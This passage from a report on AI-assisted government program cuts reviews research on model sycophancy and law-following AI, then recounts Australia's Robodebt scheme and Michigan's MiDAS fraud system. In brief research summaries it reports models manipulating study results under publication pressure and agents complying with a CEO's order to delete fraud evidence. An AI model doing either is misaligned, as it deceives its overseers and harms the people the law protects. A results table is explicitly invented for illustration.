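Earlier work cited in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) found that sycophancy increases as the user moves from asking a question to making a statement to expressing conviction. Another study, cited in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), found that "I think" sways models more than attributing the same opinion to someone else. So an official who writes "I think this program is wasteful" is likely to get more agreement than one who asks whether it is.

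*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) found that moving the instruction about output format changed how often models gave in, whatever the wording. Fox's prompt had several formatting instructions and no comparison version, so it is impossible to tell how much each part affected the answers.

Legal tasks provide some evidence. Posner and Saran varied which party in the car accident was more sympathetic, for example by making one a paramedic or a drug dealer, and GPT-5 did not favor the sympathetic one. Servantez and colleagues added opinions with no legal force to the facts of their bankruptcy cases. The strongest models mostly ignored these opinions on the shorter tasks. On the longest task, working out the best use of every exemption, all the reasoning models did substantially worse when the facts included misleading material, though irrelevant facts reduced performance more than opinions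 did.

The described setting can matter more than either. Li and colleagues tested models in two scenarios with nearly the same data and tools. The models manipulated the results in 66.7 percent of runs when preparing a journal submission and in 4.5 percent when preparing a renewal application for a government grant. This is only one pair of scenarios, but the difference makes it hard to predict how a model would behave as an "efficiency analyst" from how it behaves as a legal assistant.

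### Losses that nobody asks about

A program may have benefits that nobody has measured, and the people who would lose from its closure may be poorer than those who would gain. There seem to be no published tests of whether a model raises these points when the prompt mentions only savings. Indirect evidence suggests that models do so inconsistently.

*Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026) had GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok models allocate social budgets for Spain and Germany. All four distorted the real pattern of spending in the same way, which the study attributes to public debate, where housing and youth unemployment get far more attention than contributory pensions and routine health care. GPT-4o and DeepSeek hardly adjusted their budgets between the two countries. People have legal rights to contributory pensions, so underfunding these pensions is a legal problem as well as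 a fairness problem. But the models were designing budgets, and they might do better at assessing a single program.

Whether a model mentions fairness may also depend on who seems to be asking. *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?* (2026) found that models used more language about equity when the user appeared to be a nonbinary teenager from a minority than when the user appeared to be a white girl. The raters barely agreed on what counted as such language, so this is weak evidence. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) found more broadly that answers, including those about government benefits, shift with signs of the user's identity. A program officer and a cost-cutter could therefore receive different accounts of the same program even if neither asked for a tailored answer.

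### Developers' rules and law-following AI

The rules that developers publish for their models cover breaking the law. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI told its models to comply with applicable laws and not to take illegal actions themselves. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, includes the rule of law among the things Claude should weigh and bars it from helping a business take clearly illegal action against that business's users.

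Such rules would have done little in the 2025 cases, because asking a model whether a grant relates to DEI or whether a contract supports patient care is legal. The illegal act comes later, when someone cancels the grant without the authority to do so. To object, the model would have had to guess what the label was for and then fit its objection into Fox's 120-character limit.

Models sometimes comply even when the illegality is obvious. In *I must delete the evidence* (2026), a chief executive told AI agents to delete evidence of fraud and violence. Amazon's Nova 2 always complied and DeepSeek v3.2 refused only once, while Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 consistently refused.

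Some lawyers want AI agents to have a more general duty to obey the law. According to *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), O'Keefe and colleagues argue that developers should design advanced agents to refuse illegal actions even when those actions would serve the people the agents work for. They base this on the law for human agents, who must still obey the law when acting for someone else. Without that duty, people could profit by having an agent break the law for them.

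One objection is that legislators wrote the law for humans. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that concepts such as intent don't transfer easily to AI systems, and that actions that are harmless from one person may do damage when an AI system takes them at great speed or scale. Intent matters less here, because the statute binds the agency and not the model. Scale matters more, because an agency may be able to lawfully cancel one grant but not all of them. Posner and Saran note that judges sometimes depart from the letter of the law for good reasons, and worry that a model that never does so could harm the legal system.

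The most serious difficulty for budget decisions is that officials disagree about what the law is, as the White House and GAO do about pocket rescissions. A model that refused to help with one would impose its developer's reading on an elected government. If it deferred to the agency's lawyers instead, it would offer no protection in the cases that need it. For termination recommendations, a weaker duty would probably work better. The model could mark a program as apparently required by law, quote the provision and any competing reading, and leave the decision to the people accountable for it.

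### A paired test that would answer the question

No published study appears to test directly whether models recommend ending programs that the law requires. The experiments above include most of the methods needed for such a test. Li and colleagues varied the pressure while keeping the task the same, and Lee and colleagues varied where the rule appeared. A direct test would do both with real government programs.

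Researchers could have each model review the same 200 programs, half of which a statute requires. They would ask it twice which programs can be cut and twice which must be kept, supplying the relevant statutes one of the two times for each question. The main score would be the number of required programs that the model marks for ending. When the question is which programs must be kept, any program that the model reviews but doesn't mark to keep would count as marked for ending, and "cannot tell" would be a separate answer.

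The following results are invented to show how to read such a test. Each is the number of legally required programs, out of 100, that a model marks for ending.

| Prompt | Statutes withheld | Statutes supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Find what can be cut | 40 | 12 |
| Find what must be kept | 25 | 4 |

In this example, supplying the statutes prevents 28 of the 40 mistakes under the "cut" prompt. The model still makes 12 mistakes under that prompt, compared with 4 under the other prompt. This difference is due to the request alone, since the model had the same law in both cases. An agency could prevent the mistakes caused by missing law by adding the statutes to its spreadsheet. To deal with those caused by the request, it would have to change the prompt or run both versions and send every disagreement to a lawyer.

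Without the other 100 programs, a model that marked nothing for ending would get a perfect score. Some of the programs and statutes should be fictional, since a model may have been trained on a famous law even when the researchers withhold it. It would also help to put the statutes in the prompt for some runs and in an attached file for others, given the large difference that Lee and colleagues found.

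With five models and three repetitions, this comes to 12,000 answers, fewer than the 13,968 full agent runs in *Unfinished-Bench*. The answer key would be the expensive part. Even the Labor Department's attorneys missed many provisions, so at least two lawyers should classify each program independently, and programs on which they disagree should be scored separately.

A strong current model would probably handle clear duties well once it had the text of the law. It would be more likely to fail where Congress required a result but left the means open, or where the agency may cancel any single grant but not all of them. Some of the lists should therefore contain every grant in a required program, and the model should review those lists both one row at a time and as a whole.

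## Australia's automated welfare debts (Robodebt)

A model's correct legal analysis helps only if officials act on it. In Australia, government lawyers warned in 2014 that a plan to recover welfare overpayments, now known as Robodebt, might not comply with the law. Officials then removed the plan's central feature from the papers they gave to cabinet. Between July 2015 and November 2019, the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*.

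Robodebt used data-matching and arithmetic, not machine learning. Computers compared people's reported earnings with tax records and applied fixed rules to the difference. The government had hoped to use AI, but data scientists at the national science agency warned that the data might not be good enough, according to CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal*. Anyone could check the method by hand, and AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) argues that this made its harms predictable from the start.

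### A year's pay spread over 26 fortnights

The Department of Human Services paid benefits every two weeks, and the amount depended on what the person had earned in that fortnight, which recipients reported themselves. To find people who had reported too little, the department used income figures from the tax office, but these covered a whole year and did not reliably show when someone had earned the money.

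The department used income averaging, which meant dividing a person's pay for the year by 26 and treating the result as their earnings in each fortnight. If that figure was higher than what the person had reported for a fortnight, the department inferred that they had underreported their income.

In a simplified example, someone earns A$13,000 in the first half of a year, then loses the job and spends the remaining 13 fortnights on benefits, correctly reporting zero earnings each fortnight. In this example, the first A$100 of fortnightly earnings is exempt, and the department deducts half of the rest from the benefit.

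A$13,000 ÷ 26 = A$500 of assumed earnings per fortnight

(A$500 − A$100) × 0.5 = A$200 of assumed overpayment per fortnight

A$200 × 13 = A$2,600 of false debt

This person owes nothing. But someone who earned A$500 in every fortnight of the year, and hid those earnings while on benefits for half the year, would owe A$2,600. Both people have the same annual income in the tax records, so no calculation based on that figure can tell them apart, and somebody has to look at their payslips.

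Averaging gives the right answer when pay is steady, but people who move in and out of work often have uneven pay. Peter Whiteford, who analyzed the scheme's data for the later Royal Commission, wrote on Austaxpolicy that in 2014 about 53 percent of Australian casual workers had pay that varied between pay periods.

In 2014, before cabinet saw the plan, Human Services compared debts calculated by averaging with debts that staff had worked out manually. Just over 95 percent of them differed, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). That figure doesn't show how large the differences were, and some may have been trivial, but no one should have used the average as proof of a debt after that result.

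### What the Social Security Act required

The Social Security Act 1991 based a person's entitlement on their income in each fortnight. A person owed a debt only if the department had paid them more than they were entitled to. A calculation that did not show what they earned in those fortnights therefore could not show that they owed a debt, and demanding repayment on that basis alone was beyond the department's legal power (*ultra vires*).

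The staff who devised the plan wrote in a June 2014 paper that "legislation itself is not a barrier" and cited section 1068-G8 of the act. That section allows a form of averaging, but only in the circumstances it lists. The two officials most involved were not lawyers, and the Royal Commission found no evidence that they knew then that the plan was unlawful. They reasoned that an average was still a fortnightly amount, and that the department had always used averaging.

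The second point was partly true. Staff had occasionally averaged someone's income, usually with the person's agreement and other information suggesting that their pay had been regular. The Royal Commission accepted this as legitimate. Robodebt used the same averaging without the evidence that had made it reasonable.

### How averaging disappeared from the cabinet papers

Social Services, a separate department responsible for welfare policy and law, disliked the plan from the first meetings in October 2014. Its lawyers advised that a debt based on annual averages "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". In January 2015 an official in the department emailed Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary, and strongly advised against the plan. Wilson later agreed that the legal advice described in the email was "unequivocal". Social Services told Human Services that the plan would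 need new legislation.

By then the plan had a political sponsor in Scott Morrison, who became Minister for Social Services in December 2014 and later prime minister. Within a month of taking over the ministry, he had made clear, in public and to senior officials, that he wanted budget savings from welfare. The Royal Commission described an atmosphere of "just get it done", in which staff either kept their doubts to themselves or could not get anyone to listen.

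On January 23, 2015, Human Services sent back a draft brief without answering the legal objection. Mark Withnell, one of its general managers, had removed every reference to "smoothing", "averaging" and "apportioning", and to the need for legislation. Social Services objected again, and the version that Morrison signed on February 20 mentioned legislative change but did not make it immediately clear that averaging was the reason for it.

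The final cabinet paper, one of 51 budget proposals from the social services portfolio, did not explicitly mention averaging. It stated that there would be "no change to how income is assessed or overpayments calculated". Cabinet's Expenditure Review Committee approved it on March 25, 2015. Ministers who knew the plan only from this paper had no reason to ask whether averaging was legal.

The Royal Commission found that Morrison had learned from the earlier brief that the plan needed legislation, and should have asked why the cabinet paper indicated otherwise. By not asking, he "allowed Cabinet to be misled". The Commission also concluded that Kathryn Campbell, the head of Human Services, knew the paper was misleading and stayed silent because the government could not get the promised savings without averaging. Campbell called her failure to correct the paper an oversight.

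### The recipient had to disprove the debt

When the computer found a discrepancy, the department asked the recipient to show that they had not underreported their earnings. If they did not, it demanded repayment, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026). This reversed the usual burden of proof, under which the government has to show that someone owes it money. The designers promoted the plan as a way to reduce the burden on third parties, presumably the employers who would otherwise have had to supply pay records.

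The department pursued debts as far back as the 2010–11 financial year, so in 2016 a former student might have had to find payslips from a café job held more than five years earlier.

A pilot in May and June 2015 tested the process on 2,600 people. About 60 percent did not respond when the department tried to contact them, far more than the budget estimates had assumed. People may not respond because they have moved, are ill, don't understand the letter or no longer have the payslips, none of which is evidence that they owe money. Staff drafted a brief for Campbell after the pilot, but Withnell decided not to send it to her.

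As with the VA's ceiling-lift contract, missing information counted in favor of the cut. This raised the recorded savings, so officials looking only at the totals would have seen no sign of trouble.

Human Services reported that about 80 percent of the initial letters it sent between July and December 2016 ended in a debt, and critics called the other 20 percent the error rate. The real error rate could have been much higher. If nobody replied to a letter, the department could raise a debt using averaged income, so the 80 percent may have included many people who owed nothing.

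Some people paid, while others were pursued by debt collectors or lost their tax refunds. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Australia's Robodebt scheme* reports that the Royal Commission heard from the mothers of young men who had died by suicide after receiving debts, and that it was confident there had been other such deaths. When recipients complained publicly in early 2017, Alan Tudge, then Minister for Human Services, used information about them in the media to discourage further criticism. The Royal Commission called this an abuse of power.

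### The misled Ombudsman

In January 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, began an inquiry into the scheme. Human Services had still not obtained legal advice on averaging as the scheme used it. Its acting secretary asked for advice on January 6, but the Royal Commission found that Campbell stopped the work for fear that the Ombudsman would learn the scheme was unlawful. The department's own lawyers had found only "weak" and "unconvincing" arguments for the scheme.

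Social Services had legal advice from 2014, but Wilson did not mention it when officials met the Ombudsman's staff on January 16. The department then obtained a second, favorable advice, which the Royal Commission found was wrong and resulted from pressure on the lawyer who wrote it. Officials eventually gave the Ombudsman both documents but falsely said that the 2014 advice concerned a different proposal. They withheld the instructions to the lawyers, which would have shown that the proposal was the same.

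In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the scheme was operating consistently with the law. Human Services had paused parts of the scheme to fix practical problems, but it continued for more than two years after the report. The Ombudsman's investigation was probably the best chance to end Robodebt early, and it failed because the investigators depended on the departments for documents.

### Tribunal losses that changed nothing

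Some recipients appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could review individual welfare decisions. Schneider points out in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* that the tribunal's first tier ruled against income averaging in numerous cases. The department neither appealed these rulings nor applied their reasoning to other people's debts. An appeal would have moved the question to the tribunal's second tier, which normally publishes its decisions. The department's inaction kept the rulings out of public view and allowed the scheme to continue.

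A tribunal decision settles only the case of the person who appeals. Terry Carney, a law professor and former tribunal member, told the University of Sydney (2023) that the tribunal had dealt with just 0.05 percent of the unlawful debts. Many recipients were poor, ill or ashamed of the accusation, and a person with a small debt might reasonably have decided that paying was easier.

Deanna Amato challenged her debt in the Federal Court with help from a legal aid service. The Solicitor-General, the government's second-ranking law officer, had advised in September 2019 that aspects of averaging did not comply with the act. That November the government conceded the case, and the court declared by consent that the government's demand for payment was invalid because averaged tax data alone could not satisfy a decision-maker that Amato owed the money.

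The order covered only one person's debt, and the judge did not have to resolve a contested argument, though news reports often describe it as a ruling against the whole scheme. But the same reasoning applied to every debt based solely on averaging, and the government stopped raising such debts. In 2020 it agreed to cancel the existing ones and refund what people had paid.

### Findings against the officials

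A new government set up the Royal Commission in August 2022 under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland. It heard 115 witnesses over 303 hours, according to The New Daily (2023). In July 2023 it called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Holmes was particularly dismayed by the dishonesty and collusion that had kept the legal problem hidden, and by how little the Ombudsman, the tribunal and other checks had done to hinder the scheme.

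In a sealed chapter, the Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which initially declined to investigate. After reversing that decision, it began investigating in April 2025. A deputy commissioner led the investigation because the commissioner had a conflict of interest involving one of the six.

In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission announced in *NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals* (2026) that two of the people referred to it had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Withnell had intentionally misled officers at Social Services who were preparing the cabinet submission, and Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The investigators did not refer either to prosecutors, because key admissions could not be used in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was insufficient.

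The other four, including Morrison and Campbell, had not engaged in corrupt conduct as the law defines it. This doesn't clear them of every criticism, since someone can fail badly at a public job without being corrupt. The investigators had the Royal Commission's evidence and also heard from more than 40 witnesses, including all six, so their conclusions about who meant to mislead whom probably deserve more weight than the earlier ones.

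### Two settlements

The government wrongly collected about A$746 million from 381,000 people, according to the Blavatnik School of Government. Other published totals range from A$721 million to just over A$750 million.

A group led by Katherine Prygodicz began a class action in 2019. The parties settled in 2020, and the Federal Court approved the settlement in June 2021. Justice Murphy called the scheme a "massive failure of public administration" (Civil Service World's *Rage against the machine*). Most of the A$1.2 billion settlement reported in the press was refunds and canceled debts. The settlement added A$112 million, which included legal costs and went toward interest on what people had paid (the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*). More than half of the recipients got less than A$300 (Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt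 report*).

The Royal Commission then uncovered evidence that the claimants' lawyers had not seen. In 2024 two group members sought to reopen the settlement, arguing that it was no longer fair, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million more. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) divides this into A$475 million in compensation, up to A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million for administration. The government did not admit liability.

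The court approved the new settlement on June 23, 2026. About 125,000 people had registered, according to Garbutt-Young's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*, so the compensation averages A$3,800 each before the litigation funder's commission. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says that people who choose a fixed payment should receive it between October 2026 and March 2027, while those who want an individual assessment of their losses will wait until at least mid-2028.

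### Promised savings and final cost

Robodebt was part of a 2015 package that was supposed to save A$1.5 billion over five years. The Royal Commission estimated that the government instead spent A$971.4 million on running, suspending and winding back the scheme, and that the net cost was A$565.2 million. Shorten, in *Transcript by The Hon Bill Shorten MP*, read out both figures as the responsible minister. The difference implies that the scheme saved about A$406 million. Adding the compensation agreed in 2025 gives:

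A$565.2 million + A$475 million = A$1,040.2 million

The measure was meant to save money but cost more than A$1 billion, not counting the legal and administrative costs of the second settlement. This was clearly a large loss, though the figure is only roughly comparable with the promised A$1.5 billion in savings because the package included other measures.

The Deniliquin Pastoral Times' *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* gives a higher cost of more than A$2.4 billion, which seems to combine the two settlements with roughly A$1.75 billion in refunds and canceled debts. Returning money that people never owed is not a cost in the same sense as paying staff or lawyers, so the lower figure better measures what the government lost. Neither total includes a value for the distress or gives extra weight to losses that fell on poor people.

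The department would probably have missed its savings target even if averaging had been legal. It had overestimated both the number of debts and their average size, and it had to hire many temporary staff to handle inquiries when the online system failed.

### A savings target set before the legal question

The feature of Robodebt most relevant to AI termination recommendations is that officials put the savings in the budget before they had settled whether the plan was legal. From then on, anyone who raised the legal problem also put the budgeted savings at risk. DOGE's target of cutting 10 percent of the VA's contract spending and its plan to eliminate half of all federal regulations also came before anyone had checked item by item what the law required.

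The legal failures were different, though. Nothing in the court record suggests that the DOGE officials who cancelled the humanities grants had read the statute. In Australia, Social Services asked the right question, got good advice and passed it on, but officials at Human Services edited it out. Withnell deleted the word "averaging" from a brief. Giving a language model the text of the law might have prevented some of the American mistakes, but it would not have prevented Robodebt, because an official can just as easily delete a "required by law" label from a spreadsheet.

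Robodebt's victims could appeal, which many people who lose a program cannot do. The government could also refund their money, although it could not undo the other harm. If an agency wrongly closes a clinic program, a court cannot restore the care patients missed.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made recommendations on budget proposals that may be more relevant to AI recommendations to end programs than those it made on debt recovery. It recommended that every new policy proposal state whether it needs legislation, and that any legal advice on that question be attached when the proposal goes to other agencies or cabinet ministers. An agency could likewise keep the relevant statute and any legal objection beside each item on a list of programs to cancel until someone signs off. The Royal Commission also called for a general legal framework for automated decisions.

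Officials could get around a rule requiring them to attach legal advice by not asking for any, or by pressing a lawyer for the answer they want, as Social Services did in 2017. The Royal Commission's partial remedy was to make each proposal state whether the Australian Government Solicitor, the government's central legal practice, had reviewed and agreed with the advice. This gives the final say to lawyers outside the department that needs the savings.

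## Michigan's automated unemployment fraud findings (MiDAS)

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency treated a person's silence as evidence of fraud, much as officials under Robodebt treated it as evidence of a debt. In October 2013 the agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which processed unemployment claims, checked them for fraud and collected money from the people it flagged. Until August 2015 the agency let MiDAS issue fraud findings against claimants, often with no person involved. The agency later reversed about 70 percent of the findings it reviewed.

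### What the agency ordered

Many of the errors came from features that the agency had asked for. CSG Government Solutions, a consulting firm, managed the project and helped write the call for bids, and FAST Enterprises built MiDAS from its commercial tax software. Judge David Lawson of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan quotes the call for bids in *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*, his 2021 ruling in a lawsuit over the system. The call required MiDAS to "automatically adjudicate all issue types without staff intervention" and to decide from the information it already had if the claimant or the employer did not return a questionnaire.

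CSG also advised the agency on fraud policy. It recommended spreading earnings over the weeks of a claim when the employer did not reply and the claimant gave no credible figures, and emphasizing that the agency could find intentional misrepresentation even if the claimant never answered.

### From a mismatch to a seized tax refund

The process began when an employer's records did not match a claimant's reports, which could easily happen without dishonesty. Northern Express describes a claimant named Martin, whose part-time employer paid her every two weeks. She had to report her pay weekly, so she reported half of each paycheck for each week. Her employer reported what she actually earned each week, and because the figures differed, MiDAS found fraud. It took her a year and a half to win her case.

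Martin had averaged her pay over two weeks, but the agency, like Robodebt's designers, averaged the wages an employer reported for a whole quarter over all thirteen weeks. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter and claimed benefits for the other eight would appear to have hidden $500 in each of those eight weeks. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* also describes a major glitch in importing the agency's own records into the $47 million system, which meant that MiDAS often accused people without all the information it needed.

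MiDAS then sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire with a short deadline and processed the reply with a logic tree, a fixed chain of if-then rules. According to *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), from the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Michigan, certain answers or a failure to return the form led to a finding of fraud. But fraud requires intent, and an unanswered form is not evidence of it.

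Lawson found that the MiDAS form also did not adequately inform people that they were accused of fraud. The agency's older questionnaire had described the employer's evidence and warned that it would lead to a finding of fraud. CSG had recommended a clearer title and a statement of the possible penalty, but the agency did not follow this advice.

According to InsuranceNewsNet's *'No remedy' for unemployed falsely accused by Michigan's fraud system*, a state lawyer disclosed in court that the agency had also run MiDAS on claims from up to six years before the launch. Someone who had found a job in 2010 had little reason to keep the payslips or to expect a letter about unemployment benefits years later.

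Claimants had 30 days to contest a finding of fraud. Michigan Public (2016) reported that the agency could then take wages and tax refunds worth up to four times the amount of the alleged fraud, and that many people never received notice. Wanda Stokes, the state official who later oversaw the agency, told the Associated Press (2017) that Michigan's financial penalties for unemployment fraud were the highest in the country. If the agency decided that someone had received $2,000 too much, it could demand that money back and add a penalty of up to $8,000. MiDAS automatically sent monthly bills, set up payment plans and started the seizure of tax refunds.

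Even people who contested a finding in time could lose money. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) describes how the agency told Grant Bauserman in December 2014 that he owed $19,910. He protested on the agency's website within the deadline, but the agency took his tax refund in June 2015. That September it concluded, from information he had submitted, that he had been eligible for his benefits and had not misled anyone, and it then returned his money.

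### The agency's review of its own findings

In 2016 the agency reviewed a first batch of findings that MiDAS had made on its own. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) reports that MiDAS had flagged 53,633 cases. The agency reviewed 22,427 of them with the US Department of Labor and found that 20,965 were not fraud, an error rate of about 93%. The Sixth Circuit's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019) attributes this review to the state's Auditor General, but the agency did it.

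The full review ended in August 2017. It covered 62,784 findings against people who had not appealed, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| Findings | Number reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| First batch, decided by computer | 22,427 | 93% |
| All decided by computer | 40,195 | 85% |
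| Started by computer, then referred to staff | 22,589 | 44% |

The 85 percent figure is the better measure of fully automated findings because it covers nearly twice as many cases. If the first batch is part of the 40,195 cases, as seems likely, the agency reversed about three-quarters of the rest. SBAM's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* reports a total of 43,928 reversals.

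In most of the reversed cases, the agency said, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. They might still have had to repay the benefits, but not pay a fraud penalty. In other cases, people had not earned the averaged wages in the weeks for which they claimed benefits. So MiDAS was much worse at identifying fraud than at identifying overpayments. The agency was judging its own past decisions, so it had some reason to uphold them.

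The review left out 4,955 cases that people had resolved through appeals, about 7 percent of the reviewed and omitted cases combined. On appeal, judges upheld 8 percent of the agency's fraud findings and reversed, dismissed, changed or sent back the others, according to the audit described in FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the 8 percent doesn't represent all findings. But it suggests that the agency's figures would look slightly worse if they included the appeals.

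### Where staff took part

These figures do not establish that human review cuts the error rate in half, because nobody assigned cases to staff at random and the cases may have differed from the start. In the cases with staff involvement, the agency had also been in contact with the claimant, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017). MiDAS, by contrast, could find fraud simply because a claimant had not replied. A claimant who talks to the agency may clear up a mistake or admit to something, so the contact, rather than the staff's judgment, may explain much of the difference.

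The 44 percent figure means that nearly 10,000 findings were wrong in cases where an employee had been involved. The agency explained the reversals partway through the review, in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), when it had reviewed 14,454 of these cases and reversed 6,872. In 72 percent of the reversals, the original finding was based on wages averaged over a quarter. In another 15 percent, the agency reached the claimant and got new information. In 5 percent, there had been no overpayment, so there could be no fraud.

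The staff had therefore often relied on the same bad evidence as the computer. To correct it, they needed a weekly breakdown of wages from the employer, which the agency said was often difficult to get. The agency reversed these findings unless the employer supplied the breakdown, so some of the people it cleared may have been hiding earnings. Reversing them was still the right default, because the agency had to prove fraud and average wages could not prove it.

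A program officer who checks a model's recommendation against the project description but not the statute relies on the same incomplete evidence as the model.

### Penalties as revenue

MiDAS was supposed to save money by flagging fraud and removing human review, Bridge Michigan (2021) reported. It also brought in penalties and interest from people accused of fraud. These went into the agency's contingent fund, which grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). In December 2016 the legislature used $10 million from the fund to help balance the state budget.

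This doesn't prove that officials wanted false findings. Some of the penalties were for real fraud, and the growth figure starts two years before MiDAS began. The agency refunded $20.8 million after the full review, about 13 percent of the fund's 2016 balance, so wrongful penalties probably explain only part of the increase. In many of the reversed cases, the agency had collected none of the penalty.

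Still, the incentive was bad, because a false finding brought in as much money as a correct one and often more than the benefits in dispute. MiDAS would have looked successful to anyone who judged it by revenue. The agency's director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, testified that apart from an occasional "hiccup" the system "did what we thought it was to do". She had the automatic findings turned off in August 2015, after staff told her that MiDAS was finding fraud too often.

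An agency that cancels a grant doesn't collect a penalty, so this incentive doesn't fully apply to AI recommendations to end programs. But a wrongful cancellation adds as much to an agency's reported savings as a justified one, at least until someone reverses it.

### The legal duties the agency breached

Under Michigan law, the agency "shall designate representatives" who examine claims and determine the facts. Lawson thought it clear that MiDAS was not such a representative. The agency could use a computer to find suspicious claims, but the law required a person to decide them.

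Federal rules required the same. In September 2015 the US Department of Labor told Moffett-Massey that a finding of fraud needs a complete investigation, including a chance for the claimant to respond, and that an automated system may not make the finding. She replied that her staff had spent "countless hours" with the rules and found no such limit. The department formally found a violation that November.

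The agency's internal legal checks were weak. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who ran its policy group, testified that he had not reviewed whether income averaging was legal. He said he had advised against the logic trees for fraud findings but that his recommendations "went unheeded", though it is unclear from the record which director he told. In Australia, government lawyers had examined averaging before officials ignored them.

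The most important duty comes from the constitutional guarantee of due process. Before the government takes someone's property, it must tell them what they are accused of, in enough detail for them to respond, and give them a chance to be heard. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court required a hearing before officials stop a person's welfare payments. A vague questionnaire followed by an automatic finding falls well short of these requirements, particularly if the person first learns of the accusation when the state takes their tax refund.

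People who lose a grant program usually have no such right. The closest parallel in the humanities case is the rule that the chairperson must receive the Council's recommendation before deciding on an application. Like Michigan's statute, this rule specifies who must take part in a decision, and an agency can break either rule even if the software's answer is correct.

### Bauserman and the right to damages

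Bauserman and two others sued the agency in state court in 2015. The agency argued that they could not claim damages because the unemployment statute already gave them other remedies. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 against the agency (Bloomberg Law, *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings*, 2022). The majority held that people can sue the state for damages when it violates their rights under Michigan's constitution, unless the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government or another branch has provided an adequate remedy. It found that an appeal over benefits was not an adequate remedy because the plaintiffs were challenging how the agency had taken their property.

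Justice Clement, one of the three dissenters, would have kept an older test that weighed several factors and denied damages under it. The other two argued that only the legislature can create a right to damages. Their concern about judges taking over the legislature's role is reasonable, but a refund alone would not have compensated Bauserman for the months he went without his money. The court held that the plaintiffs could seek damages if they proved the agency had violated due process, but it did not decide whether the agency had done so. The state agreed to a $20 million settlement that October.

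### Cahoo and the contractors

Patti Jo Cahoo and other claimants sued agency officials and the contractors in federal court. In 2019, the Sixth Circuit let them proceed with a due process claim alleging that the agency had cut off benefits and seized property without proper notice or a hearing.

FAST argued that MiDAS was not a "person" who could be sued under the civil rights statute. The appeals court had already answered that "MiDAS did not create itself", much as McMahon later refused to let the government blame ChatGPT for DOGE's classifications. FAST also said it had followed the agency's instructions. Lawson rejected this defense and pointed out that FAST had agreed to make its letter templates comply with federal and state law. He found FAST's argument about causation stronger than CSG's, because FAST may have had little control over policy, but he refused to dismiss the claims against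 either firm. The claims were still pending in June 2023, and he had not found either firm liable.

Lawson's reasoning could apply to a firm that builds a cancellation tool to an agency's specifications and promises that it will follow the law. It would be harder to apply to a company like OpenAI, whose general-purpose chatbot Fox used with a question he wrote himself.

In June 2023 the Sixth Circuit gave the officials, Moffett-Massey and Geskey, qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they violated clearly established law. By then only four plaintiffs remained in this part of the case, and none had lost benefits they were still receiving. MiDAS had flagged their past claims as fraudulent, and the agency took their money months or years later, after sending notices and giving them 30 days to protest. The majority found no earlier case that made this clearly unlawful,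 and did not decide whether the notices met the constitutional standard. One of the three judges dissented in part.

### New rules and a replacement

In January 2017 Michigan's governor signed a law that bans fraud findings made without human verification, the Associated Press (2017) reported. The next month the agency settled a separate federal suit by committing to the practices it had adopted after August 2015, according to *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). These changes addressed the fully automated findings, but requiring human verification would not by itself have prevented the thousands of wrong findings in which staff had already taken part.

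The agency kept using MiDAS for other work, including during the pandemic. In November 2022 it announced that it had chosen a contractor, Deloitte, to replace MiDAS with a new system called uFACTS, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Audit of unemployment claims processing ignores context, reforms* (2023). The agency and Deloitte were still designing and building uFACTS in December 2023, ten years after MiDAS began, according to the agency's *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed* (2023).

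## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Australia and Michigan took money from people in ways their own laws did not allow. Dutch tax officials also broke the law, but their most damaging practice, reclaiming a whole year's childcare benefit over a small mistake, followed the statute as the country's highest administrative court interpreted it until October 2019.

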